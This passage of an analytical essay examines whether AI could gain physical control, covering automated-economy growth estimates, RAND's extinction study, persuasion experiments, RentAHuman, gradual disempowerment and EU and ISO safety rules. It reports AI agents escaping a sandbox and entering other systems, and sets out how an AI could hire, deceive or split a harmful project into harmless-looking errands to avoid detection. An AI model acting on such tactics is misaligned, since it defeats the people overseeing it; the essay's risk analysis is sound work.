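Here *s* is the steel one machine makes in a year, *m* is the number of machines one machine can build in a year, and *t* is the steel in each machine. With the figures above, the share is 22 ÷ 40 = 55%, and growth is 2 × 0.55 − 0.1 = 1, or 100% a year.

Binder does the same for 398 industries, and then adds one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. Every good has to satisfy a balance:

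output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + *g* × amount already installed as equipment

A computer searches for the mix of industries in which every industry can grow at the same rate, *g*, using mathematics that goes back to John von Neumann. With free labour and equipment used as much as it is now, *g* is 0.61 a year, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 1.1 years.

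Binder then adds costs and delays. In the table, each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Doubling time, equipment used as now | Doubling time, equipment used day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
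| Equipment and buildings take time to deliver | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The well-known figure of a doubling every year therefore applies to an economy that reinvests everything. Such an economy would also have a very different mix of output from today's, with machinery rising from 1.1% to 17.1% of the total and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Figures for other rich countries give similar doubling times, about 1.3 years on average.

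The estimate is less certain about the price of robots. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. With equipment used day and night, the doubling time in the second row rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years if robots and computing cost ten times as much. Binder describes the effect of a tenfold increase as insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

In the third part of the series, Binder considers other changes that would speed up growth. The automated economy could do without offices, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and revive older production methods. A steel mill from 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery, which would be an advantage once labour was nearly free. Binder estimates that these changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, but is unsure how far some of them could go.

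### A thousandfold in ten years

If output doubled every year, it would grow 1,024-fold (2¹⁰) in ten years. Binder puts the current doubling time at a few decades. If it is 25 years, output would grow by only about a third in ten years. With the 2.2-year doubling time in the last row of the table, it would grow about 23-fold over the same period.

The present economy also has too few machine tools and robot factories for growth to start at full speed. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If it then doubled every year, it would reach 64 times today's level ten years after the start, which would still be far faster than any growth on record. These figures measure physical output because prices would change so much that GDP would mean little.

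### Objections and replies

**Raw materials** might run out, but even much costlier ore would do little to slow growth at first, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Copper is among the hardest cases. According to Binder, the copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. An economy ten times as large would need roughly 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, extraction could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

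Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and economies have made larger substitutions before. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes how coal replaced energy grown on land during the Industrial Revolution, just as land might have become scarce. These are good answers to concerns about copper shortages for the first few doublings of the economy. But people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and estimates of the total resource are about seven times that, so an economy a thousand times larger would have to use mostly other materials.

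**Energy** is a tighter limit. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large would largely exhaust oil reserves, and burning coal on the scale required would be catastrophic for the climate. Running entirely on solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to about 1.5 years, and nuclear power would lengthen it to about 1.4. The solar figure assumes only four hours of storage. Binder agreed with a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that this was far too little, so the doubling time with solar power would be longer than 1.5 years.

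Permits could delay construction. Binder's faster scenarios assume that regulation takes no time. In defence of rapid growth, Binder argues that if one US state banned robot factories, a neighbour would collect the profits, and that if the United States held back, China might not. This political claim is plausible, but the input-output tables are not evidence for it. Governments do sometimes restrain profitable machines, as China reportedly did with robotaxis for a few months after the Wuhan outage.

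**Construction time** matters more as growth speeds up, because materials on a building site produce nothing while the rest of the economy doubles. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days. An average delay of one year before new buildings came into use would raise Binder's doubling time from 0.9 to about 1.2 years, and a two-year delay would raise it to 1.4.

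An average can hide one very slow industry. A reader suggested that advanced computer chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment needed, but had not investigated them in detail. An input that accounts for a small share of the cost can still hold up production. In the two-industry example, no machine can be built without its 9 tonnes of steel, however cheap the steel is.

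**Machine reliability** has a moderate effect in the same example. If 20% of machines wore out each year instead of 10%, the economy would double in 13 months instead of 12. If breakdowns kept every machine idle half the time, doubling would take almost two years. Binder's day-and-night figures allow for maintenance, but they come from a survey of factories that employ people to do maintenance. Repairs are irregular and often done in cramped spaces, and robots run by language models still fail at much simpler jobs.

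**Slow adoption** would delay growth while firms worked out how to use the technology. Binder expects a delay of a few years at most, and notes that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. But software is easier to adopt than a new factory, and an owner whose equipment still works has less reason to replace it.

Some economists raise the deeper objection that a few tasks may resist automation and hold back all the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. By their preliminary calculation, 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if US businesses had kept improving their machines but automated no more tasks. This suggests that automating the remaining tasks would have a large effect, and that better machines would achieve much less until that happened.

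Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, every worker could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold, or just over four doublings, before labour ran short. This assumes that workers could learn whatever task robots could not do. For example, a former accountant might have to learn to repair furnaces.

Building more factories would also require demand for their output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, or three to four doublings. Commenters on the estimate suggested that demand beyond that could come from arms races and projects to remake the world.

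These objections make a thousandfold increase within ten years unlikely without new technology. They are much weaker against a doubling every two or three years, provided that machines can do all the work, which is the projection's weakest assumption. Binder accepts that economists who forecast slow growth may be right to doubt full automation, but considers full automation a question about technology rather than economics.

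### Robots and factories today

Robot numbers are growing much more slowly than in these projections. In September 2026, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reported a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that rate, the number doubles in about eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, and doubling the stock in one year would have taken more than eight times as many. CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global* reports that the federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

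Humanoids are still rare in factories. The IFR counted them for the first time this year and found that companies sold about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*. Many buyers wanted them to collect training data for AI models. Carmakers that are testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten. Bank of America forecasts deliveries of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, which would mean doubling about every 13 months. Even if that happened, people would still build most of the factories and supply the parts.

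Some factories already run for long periods with nobody on the production floor. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since 2001, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. In 2012 The New York Times described a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands where 128 robot arms did the assembly, although several dozen people worked on each shift. People in such factories typically inspect products, repair machines and set them up for new models.

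Robots that assemble robots do only the last stage of production. Workers at other companies mine the ore, make the chips and generate the electricity, so a factory with almost no staff can still depend on thousands of people elsewhere.

### Who would control the production

Control of production would let an AI system, or its owner, replace lost equipment, but this would be of limited use in the short term. A fleet that doubles every year grows by about 0.19% a day, too slowly to make up for the 5% daily losses assumed for the hijacked fleet in the previous section. The system would also have to repair its robots or switch other factories to making them. Replacement would matter much more over several years.

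Factories can also supply weapons. Binder notes that military planners paid for Leontief's tables to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms. When output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Forethought warns that a country ahead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage. That is not certain, since rivals could sabotage the factories early on, and a country with nuclear weapons might deter an attack even if its industry was much smaller.

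Whoever controlled such factories would need cooperation from fewer people. Rulers have generally depended on citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and citizens have sometimes refused. Binder compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. A company with no production workers would likewise have nobody on the factory floor who could strike or tell the police what it was making.

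None of this requires an AI system with aims of its own. If a company owns the factories and AI runs them on its orders, courts can fine the company and the government can seize the factories. If a state gives the orders, its citizens may have few ways to resist, and other states may be the main check.

An AI system controls production in its own right only if it can keep its commands in force against the wishes of the people who are supposed to be in charge. Google's cooling system ran equipment but did not meet this condition, because operators could end its control at any time.

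Competition could weaken that kind of safeguard. If a company paused its factories for a year while its rivals doubled theirs, its output relative to theirs would halve. Managers who suspected a fault might therefore leave the AI system running, and control could pass to it gradually without any takeover.

The number of robots in a country also doesn't show how much control its government has over them. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a five-year plan that puts robotics at the centre of industry. The plan can steer investment, but it does not give the government direct control of each machine. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the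 philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial race.

More production could in turn lead to more intelligent AI systems. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes robots that mine materials and build and run chip factories. The extra chips would help train better AI systems, which would design better robots. In this loop, intelligence and control of resources would grow at different speeds. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as they have trained it, but Forethought expects that making millions of robots would take years. For much of that time, an AI system could plan far more than the machinery it controlled could carry out.

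## RAND's extinction study and the dispute over whether AI needs machines

An AI system that can plan far more than its machinery can carry out is dangerous only if it finds another way to act, and researchers disagree about whether it could. Much of their argument concerns human extinction. RAND, the research organisation that also produced the paper on hijacked robots, has tried to work out what an AI system would need to cause extinction.

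### How RAND tested the idea

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to disprove their starting hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

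This test is demanding because Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 people out of 8 billion, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in every two million. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so it would not meet the test, even though it would be by far the worst event in history.

The team examined three technologies. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion on each.

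| Technology | Conclusion | Main obstacle to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too dispersed, even for all 12,000 or so warheads |
| Pathogens | The team could not tell whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive the first wave |
| Geoengineering (here, releasing gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide) | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would notice manufacturing on that scale |

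The geoengineering result comes closest to disproving the hypothesis, and RAND calls it a "potential falsification". But people could attempt this without AI, so it is more a finding about the gases than about AI. RAND also considers combinations of methods, and notes that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. The team did not think extinction could happen by accident in any of the three cases.

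It concluded that an AI system would need four things:

1. **An objective** of causing human extinction.
2. **Access to key cyber-physical systems**, meaning machinery that computers control, such as chemical plants or the means of launching weapons.
3. **The ability to keep running without people** to maintain it.
4. **The ability to persuade or deceive people**, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing.

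The team believes a system that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer nevertheless considers it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

Surviving without human maintainers may be the hardest requirement for an AI to meet at present. According to the report, if enough people died, the power stations and data centres that AI runs on would almost certainly shut down. A system that planned ahead would therefore have a practical reason to keep people alive until machines could replace them. Factories that build more factories would be one way to replace human workers.

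Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. Apart from the safety research, these measures would limit the harm any attacker could do, whether an AI system, a government or a terrorist group.

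### The case that machinery is the bottleneck

RAND's requirement of access to machinery is part of a more general argument:

- A catastrophe requires a physical change, such as a spreading disease or a failed power supply.
- A physical change requires an actuator.
- AI systems command few actuators, and most of those are weak or closely limited.

If all three statements are true, AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself today, however well it reasons. People could keep it that way by being careful about what they connect to AI.

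The claim that AI controls few actuators is the easiest to check. It is broadly correct for now, because few robots can both move around and use their hands, but conditions are changing. In a later RAND scenario, AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies.

The claim that physical change requires an actuator has a more serious gap, because a person's hands can do the same work.

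Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the bottleneck argument its clearest theoretical basis in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the thing to measure is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Their example is that people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. The example supports their distinction, but it also helps their opponents, because intelligence produced those tools, although it took thousands of years and a great deal of physical work.

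Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger as a chain in which growing capability leads to growing power, and growing power leads to a loss of control. Researchers who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, usually doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to ensure that a powerful system does not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capability from turning into power.

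Many of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from older branches of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a preset threshold, and fail-safes return it to a safe state when it malfunctions. Designers can also make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor are much less enthusiastic about having a person approve every action. They expect that either the reviewer will approve actions without real scrutiny or the product will lose out to a less safe competitor that skips the review.

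*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the system. An AI system could then redesign itself repeatedly without removing them. This is true of a spring-loaded relief valve, but less clearly true of a password or a network barrier, which a system that plans better may find a way around. The guide also claims that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard. The intrusions of July 2026 count against that claim, since OpenAI's agents escaped external limits. The intrusions do not refute the general approach, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and missed several warnings.

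Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. This limit is reasonable for an essay, but it leaves out the organisations that own the most destructive machinery.

### The argument from superior intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the opposing case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone by default. He argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would need only a modest channel to the outside world, such as an internet connection. It could then get people to take the first physical steps for it by paying, persuading or tricking them. Those steps would give it better tools until it no longer needed people, so a lack of machinery would delay it but not stop it.

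Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expand the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They reject the demand for a detailed plan because a much more intelligent opponent would probably use a method that nobody had thought of. A beginner playing chess against the best program can safely predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

The chess comparison is persuasive about foresight but leaves out resources. Both players start a chess game with the same pieces. If the program had only its king and pawns against a full set, a competent amateur would beat it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a chess player can't bring in pieces from outside the game, while an AI system could earn money, hire people and copy itself. Their case depends on how quickly a system that starts with almost nothing could gain resources while its opponents tried to stop it.

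The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar argument against RAND's study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objecting that RAND gave no reason why an advanced system would limit itself to the three technologies. The objection is correct, and examining three scenarios cannot rule out a fourth. But, as one reader replied, a critic could at least describe another method. That is a fair demand of someone who claims extinction would be easy, but less fair of someone who claims only that RAND's list may be incomplete.

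The Observatory's other, more damaging objection is that an AI system would not have to kill everyone to take control, and once in control it could take as long as it liked to kill the rest. The Observatory points to the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. That is about one death per 7,800 inhabitants. RAND's threshold for extinction is therefore much too high for loss of control.

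But the example also shows that forcing a surrender can take a lot of machinery. The Dutch surrendered after a small number of deaths because the enemy army had already invaded and had aircraft ready to bomb other cities. An AI system would need a comparable way to make its threats credible, perhaps control of a power grid.

### How well AI persuades people

RAND's four requirements and Yudkowsky's argument both include persuasion, and there is now good evidence on part of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford, AISI and other institutions, in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion across 18,978 conversations.

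In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after an AI system or a person tried to persuade them in a text conversation, which usually lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. Randomly recruited workers could earn a £10 bonus for persuading, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and averaged eight hours of paid preparation.

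| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

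Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect larger than the AI average.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it provides. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. These external limits therefore removed the AI's lead without making the model less intelligent, as Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would predict. But they applied only within each conversation,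 and a system limited this way could still talk to thousands of people at once.

The fourth experiment tested actions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person over the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A system that needed helpers for years would have to keep persuading them, but it would have to persuade someone only once to get a password.

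Narayanan and Kapoor had made a narrower prediction about persuasion. They expect that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They had already dismissed tests in which people gave small sums to charity, since many people do that willingly, so the new experiments do not refute their prediction. The debaters also had no AI tools during the conversations, and the prediction covers people who use simple tools.

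However, Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on persuading people to harm themselves. Paying people for ordinary work takes much less skill than winning a debate. A courier who delivers a parcel for the usual fee, for example, is acting in his own interest and does not need to know what the parcel is for.

### When software hires people

AI agents can already post jobs and pay people for such work on RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent with no actuator was helping to run a convention when it noticed that the beer was running low, and it paid someone to bring more, which arrived.

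Willing people are plentiful. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports hundreds of thousands of registered workers. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites a WIRED count of more than 518,000 by mid-February, or about 47 for every job advertised.

Getting a job done through RentAHuman is harder. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 job collecting something from a post office, which attracted 30 applicants but was still not done. When the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing. The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator is more optimistic and mentions a laundromat managed by AI, but this is the company's own account.

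RentAHuman therefore shows that an agent can pay to have something done in the physical world, but gives little reason to think that it can do so reliably. The site also does not show what an agent would choose to do on its own, because the agent may be posting an advertisement on its owner's instructions. RentAHuman is a young company, though, and its failures are weak evidence about other ways an agent could pay for physical work. Courier firms and parts suppliers also take orders online and have much more practice at fulfilling them.

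### Help that is slow and visible

Even reliable helpers would leave two obstacles. People can notice that something is wrong, and physical work takes time.

The chance of being noticed depends on how suspicious the request is. Suppose an AI system asks many people for help with something, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing, independently of the others. Each also has some chance of reporting the request. For *n* people:

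chance that someone agrees = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

chance that nobody reports it = (1 − chance that one person reports it)ⁿ

| People asked | Someone agrees | Nobody reports it, if 1 in 100 would | Nobody reports it, if 1 in 10,000 would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.004% | 90% |

If one person in 100 would report the request, a search long enough to find a helper will almost certainly expose the system. If the request looks ordinary, few people would report it and many more would agree. An intelligent planner would therefore try to divide a harmful project into errands that each look harmless. Each helper would then be less likely to suspect anything, but the project would require more helpers, payments and coordination, all of which leave records. Those records would expose the project only if someone examined them, and two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's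 models entered had noticed nothing.

Time is the other obstacle. A new material or a new machine usually needs several rounds of experiment:

total time = number of rounds × (time to think + time to run the experiment)

If a project takes 40 rounds, each with two weeks of thinking and two weeks in the laboratory, it lasts 160 weeks. A system that thought instantly would still need 80 weeks, half the original time, because faster thinking doesn't speed up chemical reactions or cell cultures.

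Yudkowsky has long argued that a much better reasoner would also need far fewer experiments, because it would learn more from each. If it needed ten rounds instead of 40, the project would take 20 weeks. It might also run several experiments at once, if it had the laboratories. The number of rounds it could save probably differs by field. A reasoner can work out a bridge's strength from known physics, but a new drug's effect on the human body is still hard to predict without testing it.

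These delays give people an opportunity to intervene, but only if they are looking.

### Handing over control voluntarily

Both sides mostly imagine an AI system trying to gain control while people try to withhold it. Some researchers think people may instead hand over control voluntarily because AI does the work faster or at lower cost. The AI would then not need to persuade anyone or break into systems.

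One expert quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* distinguishes a sudden "rogue AI" event from slower "gradual disempowerment". The expert thinks that one or the other is more likely than not to leave people powerless and possibly extinct. The gradual process does not depend on an AI that outwits everyone.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe disempowerment as a process in which people transfer important decisions to AI, gradually lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic means of getting it back. No disaster has to occur, and people might remain alive and even prosperous. This is an exception to the claim that every catastrophe requires a sudden physical change. They add that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace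 the system.

Plenty of evidence supports the first step. Google's staff, for example, asked for AI to control cooling directly. Researchers at RAND describe governments rapidly adopting AI in everything from administration to national defence. They expect misbehaviour by AI, including physical damage, to become an ordinary risk for companies and countries.

The change could be large even if no single step looked important. If an organisation each year stopped requiring human approval for a tenth of the decisions that still needed it, 90% of the original decisions would need approval after one year, but only about 35% would after ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

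Others expect the handover to be slower or to correct itself. Thompson, a journalist, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. They also point out that regulation ended earlier races to cut safety costs, for example in steamboats, mining and meatpacking.

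Those precedents are encouraging for systems that fail visibly. The public has a reason to demand new rules after a steamboat explodes, but nobody has a reason to take control back from an AI system that has done its job well for ten years. *AI is not normal technology*, a review of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that adoption in safety-critical fields is slow, but disputes their view that AI will remain a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Slow adoption gives people more time to test each step, but does not guarantee that they will still be able to reverse it.

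Voluntary handover also means that organisations can meet some of RAND's requirements for the AI. An organisation that puts AI in charge of a chemical plant has given it access to machinery, and if the organisation also automates maintenance, it has begun to give the AI the ability to run without people. Physical control is still necessary in this case, but that requirement no longer protects people because the AI already has the control. The system would still need a harmful objective and a way to keep people from noticing it.

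### The premise in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Yudkowsky does not claim that an AI could affect the physical world by thought alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They disagree about whether a very capable system could gain physical control that people were trying to deny it.

RAND's four requirements can make the difference concrete. Suppose that a future system has a 1 in 10 chance of meeting each one. If the requirements are independent, the chance of meeting all four is:

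0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that a system able to persuade and deceive people would have a 9 in 10 chance of using that ability to gain access to machinery, and a 9 in 10 chance of then using the machinery to maintain itself. The chance becomes:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, or about 1 in 120

These probabilities are invented, but the 81-fold difference comes entirely from whether meeting one requirement helps with the next. People who regard physical control as a bottleneck treat the requirements as largely separate barriers, while those who accept Yudkowsky's argument expect sufficient intelligence to remove most of them together.

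This dispute stems from a disagreement about whether the people overseeing AI can keep up with it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. If they are right, overseers would improve along with the systems they oversee, and a limit that works today could keep working. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the most capable systems to far surpass their overseers, who could not safely rely on similar systems for help because those systems might have the same faults.

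The evidence from 2026 does not settle this, because defenders were not closely watching the agents that escaped OpenAI's sandbox, and people in the persuasion experiments had no AI help during the conversations. A better test would set successive models against competent defenders with their own AI tools and measure whether the same external limits held each time.

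## How laws, safety standards and company policies weigh physical control

Researchers disagree about whether limits on an AI system's access can be reliably enforced, but engineers, legislators and AI companies have already had to decide which systems need the strictest rules. Car engineers base that decision on the harm a fault could cause on the road, while AI companies base it mostly on a model's capabilities. The European Union uses both approaches, in separate parts of one law.

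### How engineers rate a fault in a car

ISO 26262 is an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it list the ways in which a function could fail and rate each resulting hazard on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous.
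- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3. It is C1 if people can easily avoid the harm by reacting in time, and C3 if they would find it difficult or impossible.

A table in the standard converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most care. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. If none of the classes is zero, the table gives the same results as a simple sum:

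| S + E + C | Rating |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | Quality management |
| 7 | A |
| 8 | B |
| 9 | C |
| 10 | D |

Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, applied the standard to software that steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. Suppose this software switches off without warning on a motorway. A crash could be fatal (S3), and motorway driving is common (E4). A driver who is paying attention can easily take over (C1), so the sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which gives a B. If the driver has stopped watching the road, controllability becomes C3 and the sum rises to 10, which gives a D. The classes here are illustrative, but the study reached the same two ratings.

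Inattention is a realistic assumption. The study cites simulator experiments in which people who had used automated driving for less than an hour took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than they did when driving manually. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), the car travels another 24 to 45 metres in that time.

If the software steers too hard and takes the car out of its lane, the rating is D even with an attentive driver. The study did not assume any limit on the steering force, so the driver might be unable to overcome it. Actuator authority therefore affects the rating mainly through controllability. A cap on that force that always let the driver overpower the motor, like the cap Boeing added to MCAS, could lower the rating.

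The ISO 26262 rating does not depend on how intelligent the system is. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that controllability means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics. A fixed rule and a neural network that command the same steering motor therefore start with the same rating. For highly automated cars, which may have no steering wheel or pedals, Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance on controllability and assumed C3, the least controllable class. Better driving software might make dangerous commands rarer, but it would not lower such a car's rating. This is reasonable because the rating determines how carefully engineers must guard against a fault and does not predict how often one will happen.

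Removing the driver also changes the requirements for the rest of the car. If power steering fails in an ordinary car, the system can switch off gradually, warn the driver and let them steer manually. The study found that this may not be safe when an automated system uses the same steering motor and nobody is ready to take over. The car then needs another way to steer, even though the motor is no more powerful than before.

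ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electronics, so it does not apply when a camera works but its software fails to recognise a pedestrian. NHTSA notes in a companion study that such perception errors need a separate analysis, and another standard, ISO 21448, covers them.

The ratings also apply to one vehicle at a time. A robotaxi that stops on a quiet street might be rated S1, E4 and C1, which adds up to 6 and requires only quality management. Each car in a fleet of 1,000 would get the same rating, and no step in the calculation includes the effect of them all stopping together, as more than 100 did in Wuhan.

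### The EU's rules for uses

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties that depend on how people use an AI system and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its provider must manage risks, keep technical records, test accuracy and robustness, and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties do not depend on the system's general intelligence, so they can apply even to a small model trained on one company's pumps.

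How much physical control the EU AI Act covers depends on what counts as a "safety component". The Act defines this as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. But its introductory text describes the safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. On that reading, an AI system that monitors for dangerous pressure is high-risk, while one that runs the pumps might not be, even though it has far more control over the water.

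Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 make the definition more precise. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, says AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance are not automatically high-risk if their failure poses no danger to health or safety. A program that reduces a water plant's electricity bill could qualify, unless its failure could leave a town without water. For AI in regulated products, Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* says a system can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever purpose its maker states.

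The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready.

| Duties | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, including infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
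| Enforcement of the general-purpose model duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The EU can therefore enforce its rules for capable models 16 months before its rules for AI in waterworks and power grids apply. In the meantime, infrastructure companies have to follow other safety and cybersecurity laws.

The delay could have lasting effects. According to Cooley, a supplier that lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline may keep selling the same model afterwards without new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. A controller installed in one waterworks in 2027 could then be installed in 500 more, and that growth in physical control would not by itself trigger the Act's high-risk duties.

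The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws. The EU's Machinery Regulation covers many robots, and *Embodied AI* criticised its overlap with the Act as confusing. The 2026 amendments removed most of this overlap by moving machinery to Annex I, Section B, the same part of the Act as vehicles. The Commission must now add the relevant health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery rules.

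Legal summaries differ on which deadline this leaves for robots. Paul, Weiss lists both machinery and vehicles under August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* applies that date only to products in Section A. Machinery is no longer in that section, and vehicles never were. If Cuatrecasas is right, robot makers should follow the changes to the machinery rules instead of preparing for the August 2028 deadline.

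### The EU's rules for models

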